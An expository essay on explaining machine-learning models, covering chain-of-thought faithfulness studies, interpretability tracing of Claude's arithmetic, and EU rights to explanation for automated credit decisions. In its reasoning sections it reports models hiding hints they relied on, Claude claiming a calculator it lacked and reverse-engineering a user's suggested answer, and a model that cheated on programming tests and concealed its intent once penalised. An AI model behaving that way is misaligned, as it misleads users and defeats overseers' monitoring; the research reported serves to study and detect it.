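*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves more general results of this kind. It calls an explanation informative if it narrows the functions the model could be to a less complex set. SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth, and two other common methods fail it for smooth functions. The explanations become informative with a guarantee that the model is simple enough or that the same explanation holds for similar inputs. The paper concludes that explaining arbitrarily complex models one case at a time is bound to fail. Real models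 may be simpler than the theorems allow for, but someone would have to show that. An applicant with a single question also doesn't need a general explanation, because the bank can change "steady job" to "no steady job" and rerun the model.

Researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare with the one a method produces. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) suggests checking whether different methods agree. Because the methods may all be wrong together, each should first be shown to give consistent explanations for closely related cases. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues exposed some bad methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers. Some saliency maps hardly changed, so they could not have been showing what the network had learned.

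A perfectly faithful explanation of a model may still be false of the world. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) point out that accuracy tests compare a model's predictions with what happens, and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model, so neither examines how the world produces the outcome. For example, a faithful account of the networks that predicted orbits from a hundred past positions would mention fitted ellipses and might leave out gravity. Oh and Jin accept that such explanations can suggest hypotheses, as long as scientists look for independent evidence.

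### Labels for neurons

In 2023 Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tested verbal labels on a large scale. They gave the language model GPT-4 excerpts of text, along with how active one neuron in GPT-2 XL was at each word, and had it write a short description of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the neuron's activity on other excerpts. The label's score measured how closely the predicted and real activity rose and fell together, from about 0 for a useless label to nearly 1 for an accurate one, such as "years" for a neuron that responds to years. The 1.7 per cent of neurons that Cammarata could interpret had labels that scored above 0.7, so each label accounted for at least about half the variation in its neuron's activity (0.7² = 0.49).

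A low score may mean that GPT-4 wrote a bad label, or that the neuron has no short description. A high score doesn't guarantee that the label is accurate. Later that year Jing Huang and colleagues tested labels that had scored well. They checked whether each neuron responded to everything the label covered and to nothing else, and whether changing the neuron's activity changed how the model handled the concept. Even the labels with the highest confidence contained many errors, and changing the neurons' activity had little or no effect of the expected kind. A neuron's activity can therefore track a concept while having little or no influence on how the model handles it.

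### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced a calculation in much more detail and then compared it with the model's own account. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59, and it answered 95. To find out how, they used a second network trained to imitate the output of the model's neurons. This network has 30 million units called *features*. Few are active at once, and many are easier to interpret than neurons. The researchers calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the answer, removed the weak connections, and grouped features that seemed to have the same function. To label the features, they recorded each one's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

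Researchers found that a language model adds 36 and 59 along separate, parallel paths. One is approximate, and combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. Another uses only the last digits, and gets a sum ending in 5 from numbers ending in 6 and 9. Together these give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The second network only imitates the model, so these paths were still a hypothesis. The researchers tested it by changing activity in Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer became 98, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the answer was 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, so the account is good but incomplete.

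Its labels were also too narrow. Someone who had studied the feature for adding 6 and 9 only on sums would not have expected it in a list of academic references, but it became active there just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal publishes one volume a year, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

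*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, gives a different account of addition. It found that three mid-sized language models arrange numbers along a kind of helix, and it proposes that the models add by manipulating these helices, much as the small network in the previous section adds angles. This account may be compatible with the earlier one, since it mainly describes how models represent numbers, while the earlier one describes the steps from the question to the answer.

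Next, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests a reason for the mismatch. Claude learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but nobody had written down how a network like Claude could add internally, so it developed its own method during training.

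Claude's reply describes a correct way to add, and anyone who follows it will get 95. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the reply is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful. People give accounts like this too. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When the researchers asked why, none of the shoppers mentioned the pair's position.

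### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude gave its account of the addition after it had answered. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each word they produce depends on the words before it, so this reasoning can affect the answer as well as describe it.

Claude's written reasoning only sometimes matches its internal computation. Lindsey and colleagues traced a problem that required the square root of 0.64 and found that Claude worked out the square root of 64, as its text suggested. Another problem required five times the cosine of 23,423. Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the researchers found no trace of a calculation. When the user mentioned having worked out the same problem by hand and got 4, Claude worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and presented the resulting 0.8 as the cosine, which is actually about 0.76. When the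 researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the supposed calculation changed to match it. In the square-root problem, a wrong suggestion didn't affect Claude's answer.

This kind of tracing takes Anthropic's researchers a few hours even for a question of a few dozen words, so larger studies use planted hints. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint:

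faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers the hint changed

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights, which answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six misleading hints. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across the models. It also depended heavily on the hint. Models acknowledged the hint in 79.4 per cent of cases when it came from unauthorised access to the answer key, but in only 35.5 per cent when it was a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

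These rates also depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, models acknowledged it 97.3 per cent of the time under a scoring method that counted almost any mention of the professor, but 53.9 per cent under one that counted only reasoning that relied on the professor's view. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Some models may also have alternated between two answers and switched for reasons unrelated to the hint, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge.

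It matters which text people read as well. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the same models' reasoning and final answers separately for words connected with the hint. Of 10,506 cases in which a model gave the answer the hint suggested, the percentages were:

| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4 | 55.4 |
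| Reasoning does not | 0.5 | 11.8 |

In more than half of the cases, a hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. The figures are approximate because the search terms included words such as "consistent" and "evaluation", which a model may use for reasons unrelated to the hint.

*Lie to Me* also reports a result by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. A model that usually acknowledges one kind of hint may therefore rarely acknowledge another.

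*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares cases in which one model gave opposite answers to the same question. Excluding the final attribution, the reasoning was 96 per cent as similar as when the answers agreed. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed along with its answer. The similarity suggests that much of the text had little to do with the choice, but it is weaker evidence than the hints, because two honest arguments can share nearly every step and still reach opposite conclusions over a single premise.

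### Penalising what a model writes

If models leave things out, developers might try to train them to write better reasoning, but this can go wrong. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks. It sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and it often wrote in its reasoning that it meant to cheat. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed such a plan, the model learned to hide its intention and kept cheating.

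The model's open mentions of cheating therefore fell more than its cheating did, so anyone judging the training by the text would have overestimated its success. Baker and colleagues recommend that developers avoid putting strong pressure of this kind on what models write in their reasoning.

Rewarding only correct answers does not make the text complete either. Chen and colleagues trained models on tasks where exploiting a hint earned rewards. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

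### Do explanations help readers judge a model?

A faithful explanation is of little use if readers can't tell it from an unfaithful one. In 2023 David Martens and colleagues had a language model turn SHAP results into stories, and more than 90 per cent of the members of the public they surveyed found the stories convincing. This shows that people like such stories, but an accurate story about either of the two banks would be just as convincing, and readers still couldn't tell which bank had written it.

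Other experiments measured whether people made better decisions. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with the help of an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but explanations did not improve them further. People who received explanations accepted the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong.

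Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people put too much trust in language models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their judgements improved when the wording reflected how certain the model was. The illusion of explanatory depth may add to the problem, since readers who can follow each sentence may overestimate how much they have understood.

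Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI that sometimes gave the wrong exit. In difficult mazes, people followed its wrong answers less often if the explanation made the mistake easy to find. A paragraph about why a loan applicant is risky rarely allows such a check unless it mentions facts the reader can look up.

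### Does understanding models require new words?

Ordinary language may also lack words for what a model has learned. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines use different concepts. Researchers at OpenAI found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new word, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that what the neuron tracks probably differs from the human concept of sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. Without such reminders, they argue, researchers tend to find the human concepts they hoped to find.

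Hewitt and colleagues also want words that people can use in sentences. A list of every weight is too detailed to use, and a description of the outputs alone leaves out too much. They grant that a long enough description in ordinary words might work, but compare it to having to describe a house every time one wants to mention it.

Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it. In one test, the model had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69 per cent of the time, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.69. The model kept guessing 5 or 7, so even a hundred tries gave it about a 20 per cent chance of finding the number. With a new word trained to mean "diverse", its guesses varied much more. But people supplied the concept of diversity, so the experiment shows that a new word can control a model,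 but doesn't show that the model had a concept people had no word for.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, came closer to testing that. The researchers trained new words for seven kinds of response, such as flattery or very short answers, and asked the model to describe each word in English. They then replaced each new word in the requests with its description and measured how far the responses moved from the model's usual behaviour towards the training examples. On average, the new words closed 92 per cent of the gap and the descriptions closed 83 per cent. For one concept, overusing the word "like", the description closed only 32 per cent, while the new word closed 103 per cent.

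So English worked rather well, although people had defined all seven concepts and could already describe them. Surprisingly, the model offered "lack" as a synonym for its one-sentence style. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", the average length of its responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and another Google model also gave much shorter responses. No English speaker would guess this meaning, so the word works in a prompt but misleads a human reader. This supports the warning about familiar words more than it supports the need for new ones.

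### How physicists changed "force" and "spin"

Physicists have often had to describe things that ordinary language had no word for, and they have sometimes reused an existing word instead of inventing one. "Force" already meant strength or compulsion when Newton gave it a narrower meaning. For a long time it also had competing technical meanings. Leibniz measured a moving body's force by its mass times the square of its speed, while followers of Descartes used its mass times its speed. The two sides argued for decades about which was right. Physicists now find both quantities useful, the first closely related to energy and the second to momentum. As late as 1847, Helmholtz called the conservation of energy the conservation of "force". Giving energy its own name helped to end the confusion, which is a point in favour of Hewitt and colleagues.

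The physics term "spin" is evidence against them. In 1925 George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit proposed that electrons rotate, which explained certain details of the light from atoms. But a ball as small as an electron would have to rotate so fast that its surface would move faster than light. Physicists dropped the idea of a rotating ball but still use the word. Measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives one of only two values, and the electron must be turned around twice before its quantum state returns to what it was. Nothing that people ordinarily call spinning behaves like this, yet physicists rarely misunderstand one another, because equations and experiments determine what they mean by the word.

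An old word can therefore serve for a new concept if people agree on what follows from applying it. It can still mislead beginners, like the students who thought that a curved tube gives a ball curving "momentum". A new word avoids that mistake but explains nothing by itself. A new word for a machine's version of sentiment only labels something that is still unexplained, much as Leibniz thought "attraction" did, until someone can state what that version responds to and what it changes. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

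Physicists also had the advantage that every electron has the same spin, so the word "spin" has stayed useful for a century. A concept in one network may not exist in the next version. The word "lack" did carry over from one model to another, but Google made both models.

### Why people still need words

Despite these faults, an explanation in words lets people dispute, test and compare the reasons for a decision, which they could not do with a list of several billion weights. If a bank writes that it refused a loan because the applicant had no steady job, she can object that she has had the same job for nine years. She can ask whether the job would have changed the decision, and the bank can run the model again to find out. She can also compare the reason with the one another bank gave her.

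A definite statement can also be shown to be false, which makes it useful even when its source is unreliable. Because Claude's account of carrying the 1 described particular steps, Lindsey and colleagues could show that it was wrong. Written reasoning also gives investigators somewhere to start. In Young's keyword search, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for the final answers.

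In 2023 Yanda Chen and colleagues turned this into a general test. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can. A reader would then expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it doesn't, the explanation did not describe how the model reached its answer. Chen and colleagues found that language models' explanations often led readers to wrong predictions, and that explanations people found more plausible did not lead to more accurate ones. Testing a model on related questions therefore reveals more about whether its explanation is faithful than judging how plausible the explanation sounds.

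## When should people insist on an explanation they can follow?

A bank that doubts its model's explanation can test the model on related cases, and the results might be enough for its purposes. An applicant the bank has turned down cannot run those tests, so she may need an explanation she can follow. The demand claim, that people should insist on an intelligible explanation before relying on any theory or model, does not account for this difference. Its critics reply that people have often been right to rely on things nobody could explain.

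### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that regulators should require evidence that a model is accurate and reliable at a specific task, and should not give up accuracy to make it explainable. He used examples from medicine. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. Psychiatrists have used lithium for bipolar disorder since the mid-twentieth century and still disagree about how it works. If doctors had insisted on knowing the mechanism first, generations of patients would have gone without both drugs.

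London also points out that medical theories are often wrong. For example, patients who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The reasoning was easy to follow, but in a trial reported in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

These examples support models that researchers have tested in the same way, by using them on patients and recording what happens. Often, though, researchers only compare a model's predictions with old records. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A readable set of rules learned from the records included one saying that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. The pattern was real,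 because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. Sending them home would have been dangerous. A neural network predicted deaths more accurately, but the team decided not to use it because it had presumably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody would notice.

A trial that used the network to decide which patients to send home could also have revealed the danger, but only after some of those patients had died. So it can be safer to find out what a model relies on before testing it on people, even if nobody can follow the rest of how it works.

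### A refused loan

Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people who ask for interpretability usually want something else, such as good reasons to believe a model's results or assurance that it does not discriminate. Often they can get this without an explanation. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers almost 5,000 invented CVs with randomly assigned names. Employers replied to 9.7 per cent of the CVs with white-sounding names and 6.5 per cent of those with Black-sounding names. This revealed discrimination without any employer explaining a decision.

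An auditor can run the same kind of test on a network by changing one input at a time. But if the network infers an applicant's race from the postcode, changing the name won't reveal this, so the auditor still has to know something about what information the network uses. Krishnan is still broadly right that interpretability is a means to an end, and that whether to insist on it depends on the purpose.

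Suppose a self-employed woman asks a bank for €10,000 to replace her work van. The bank earns €800 if a borrower repays such a loan and loses €9,200 if the borrower defaults, so it breaks even when the risk of default is 8 per cent (0.92 × 800 = 0.08 × 9,200). Its neural network estimates her risk at 12 per cent, so the bank refuses the loan.

An economist who studies why people default would want an explanation like this:

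> Self-employed people often default because their income can stop without warning while their payments continue. When lenders let a randomly chosen group postpone one payment a year, fewer of them defaulted.

This is a short narrative that relies on a general rule, and its evidence comes from an experiment outside the network. The network might have helped the economist decide where to look, but its track record cannot replace the explanation, since a network could predict defaults very well from the kind of phone people own. Insisting on an explanation makes sense for discovery because the economist is trying to find one. The explanation need not be intuitive, and the bank can keep using the network in the meantime.

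The bank's risk manager wants to know whether the network will stay reliable, and needs mainly a track record:

> Of the last 1,000 borrowers with an estimated risk of 6 per cent, 63 defaulted. Unemployment was low throughout. The estimates depend heavily on recent income, so we will test the network again if unemployment rises.

If the estimates are right, about 60 of the 1,000 should default, though the exact number will vary by chance, usually between 45 and 75. A count of 63 is therefore consistent with the estimates, while 90 would suggest they are too low. The last sentence is about what the network relies on, which matters because the record covers only good economic times.

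The record also leaves out everyone the bank refused, because the bank never learns whether they would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a random few of them, but not by understanding the network better. For applicants like this woman, the bank would lose about €400 per loan on average if the 12 per cent estimate is right (0.88 × 800 − 0.12 × 9,200 = −400).

### Why a formula was not enough

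A credit model's good track record doesn't help an applicant who thinks the bank is wrong about her in particular. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what someone in her position can ask for. The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which sells such assessments.

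Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions based solely on automated processing. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet for this information. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed the rest was a trade secret. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, although the phone company had refused her for bad credit.

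An Austrian court decided in 2019 that CK was entitled to more information, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the decision. She went to court again, and an expert listed what Dun & Bradstreet should hand over, including the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

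The Viennese court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required. In February 2025 the judges answered that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. They reasoned that the right exists to let people express their view of a decision and contest it, which people cannot do well without understanding the reasons for it. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough by itself, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse a company from explaining it. The judges suggested that telling CK how far different data about her would have changed the result could be enough.

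For this purpose, the Court accepted a form of the demand claim. It asked for an explanation that CK could follow, so one that only an expert could follow would not be enough. The words "actually applied" also rule out an easy explanation that does not match the calculation. Checking whether the two match may still require the formula. A company that claims the formula is secret must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

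On this approach, the bank might write to the woman:

> We estimated a 12 per cent risk that you would not repay, and our limit is 8 per cent. We used your income, your debts, your type of work and two payments you missed in March. Without the missed payments, the estimate would have been 7 per cent and we would have made the loan. Halving your debts would have lowered the estimate only to 10 per cent.

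She can now object that she made both payments on time. The bank can produce this letter by rerunning the network with altered data, while a chatbot asked for reasons might invent them. If the bank used a readable model, as Rudin recommends, it could take the reasons directly from the rules. What-if statements like those in the letter would also distinguish the two imaginary banks whose SHAP stories were identical. But a bank chooses which changes to mention, so it could leave out the one that would help an applicant most.

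The law behind the ruling may change. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, EU member states have agreed on a negotiating position on amendments to the GDPR. Talks with the European Parliament are to follow once it has agreed on its own position.

### The right to explanation in the AI Act

A bank employee often makes the final decision after reading a network's estimate. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers such decisions too. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask whoever used a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role and of the main elements of the decision. The Act lists systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that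 the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and if no other EU law already gives people this right.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it is unclear how much people can use it yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not postpone this article but moved the main obligations for listed systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* includes the rules for classifying a system as high-risk among those that start on the later date. A bank could therefore argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of systems.

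Even after that date, the Act will not apply to most high-risk systems that were already on the market, unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

A Bulgarian court has asked the Court of Justice to interpret Article 86 of the AI Act. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025), a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer questioned how the company's system had calculated the fees. The ruling may not help loan applicants much, since a billing program is not obviously a high-risk system. Article 86 doesn't mention contesting a decision, but BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues that explanations must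 let people contest decisions.

### Who answers for the mistake?

Suppose the woman was right, and her payments failed because of a fault in the bank's own system. Someone who wants to hold the bank responsible needs a narrative about people:

> Testers reported in January that the network counted payments that had failed because of the bank's own faults. Correcting this would have taken two months, and the head of lending decided not to wait. The employee who refused the loan did not know about the report and had no power to change the estimate.

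Neither the network's formula nor its track record would reveal any of this. Because of hindsight bias, the testers' warning will look more obvious now than it did in January, so a report written at the time is better evidence than anyone's memory. The investigator still needs one fact about the network, that the missed payments changed the result, and can establish it by rerunning the network.

Sometimes knowing what data a system uses is enough to judge it. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million, partly for using applicants' nationality in a system that flagged childcare benefit claims as risky. The administration had no right to use nationality in this way, whatever the system did with it.

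The head of lending is still responsible for deciding to use the network, even if nobody could have foreseen a mistake because nobody understood it. Otherwise a bank could escape blame by choosing a model that nobody can follow.

### Are machines held to a higher standard?

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people often expect more transparency from machines than from one another. We accept a loan officer's reasons without asking what happened in their brain, even though those reasons may be wrong, as they were for the shoppers who never mentioned the position of the stockings. Zerilli and colleagues think the same kind of reasons should be enough from machines.

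This is a good objection to demanding a full account of a network's weights before a bank may use the network. It doesn't apply to the ruling on CK's phone contract, since we would also expect a loan officer to say which facts mattered and what would have changed the decision.

There are also reasons to ask more of machines than of people in some respects. One officer's prejudices affect only the applicants that officer sees, and another officer may decide differently, whereas a flawed score from a company like Dun & Bradstreet can affect a person's dealings with every business that buys it. People also know roughly what mistakes to expect from other people, but few would have expected a network to mistake a panda for a gibbon because of faint noise in the image. It is also reasonable to ask for more when it is easy to provide, and a bank can easily rerun a network with one fact changed,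 which it cannot do with an officer who already remembers the case.

### When the stakes are higher

The standard may also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Sullivan argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that when the potential harm is greater, we need more outside evidence connecting a model to the world and more assurance that an explanation of the model is faithful. She would require more of both for the network that classified people's sexual orientation than for one that reads handwritten numbers, because people have used theories about faces and character to justify racism and eugenics.

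Her argument also applies to the data. Emma Pierson and colleagues studied racial bias in American police stops using records in which officers had noted each driver's race. They suggested that having a third person judge race from the driver's licence photograph instead might reduce errors. If a model wrongly found no bias, nobody would act to correct the bias.

Comparing the expected costs makes the argument more exact. Suppose a claim has a probability p of being true. Accepting it would cost F if it is false, and rejecting it would cost M if it is true. Accepting it is better on average if

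(1 − p) × F < p × M, which means p > F/(F + M)

If accepting a false claim is as bad as rejecting a true one, a probability above 50 per cent is enough to accept a claim. If it is 19 times as bad, the probability must be above 95 per cent. If both errors become a hundred times worse, the threshold stays the same, so high stakes alone do not raise it. In London's examples, the stakes were high on both sides, because withholding a drug that works also harms patients.

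High stakes make it worth using more resources to gather evidence before deciding. Sullivan gives the example of choosing between two methods of interpreting a model, where the more reliable one needs much more computing power. Using that extra power is easier to justify if the model could do serious harm.

Sullivan limits her conclusion to whether a model can explain something or help people understand it. She does not argue that people must understand a model before using it, and she allows that some high-stakes uses may need less transparency. A hospital could therefore use the mole classifier on the kinds of skin it has been tested on without accepting that it explains melanoma.

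The same formula sets the bank's threshold for the chance of repayment at 9,200/(9,200 + 800), or 92 per cent, but this counts only the bank's own money. If a wrong refusal also costs the woman €3,200 in lost work, M rises from €800 to €4,000 and the threshold falls to about 70 per cent. With an estimated 88 per cent chance of repaying, she would get the loan. Someone at the bank has to decide whether to count her losses, and she can dispute that decision without knowing how the network works.
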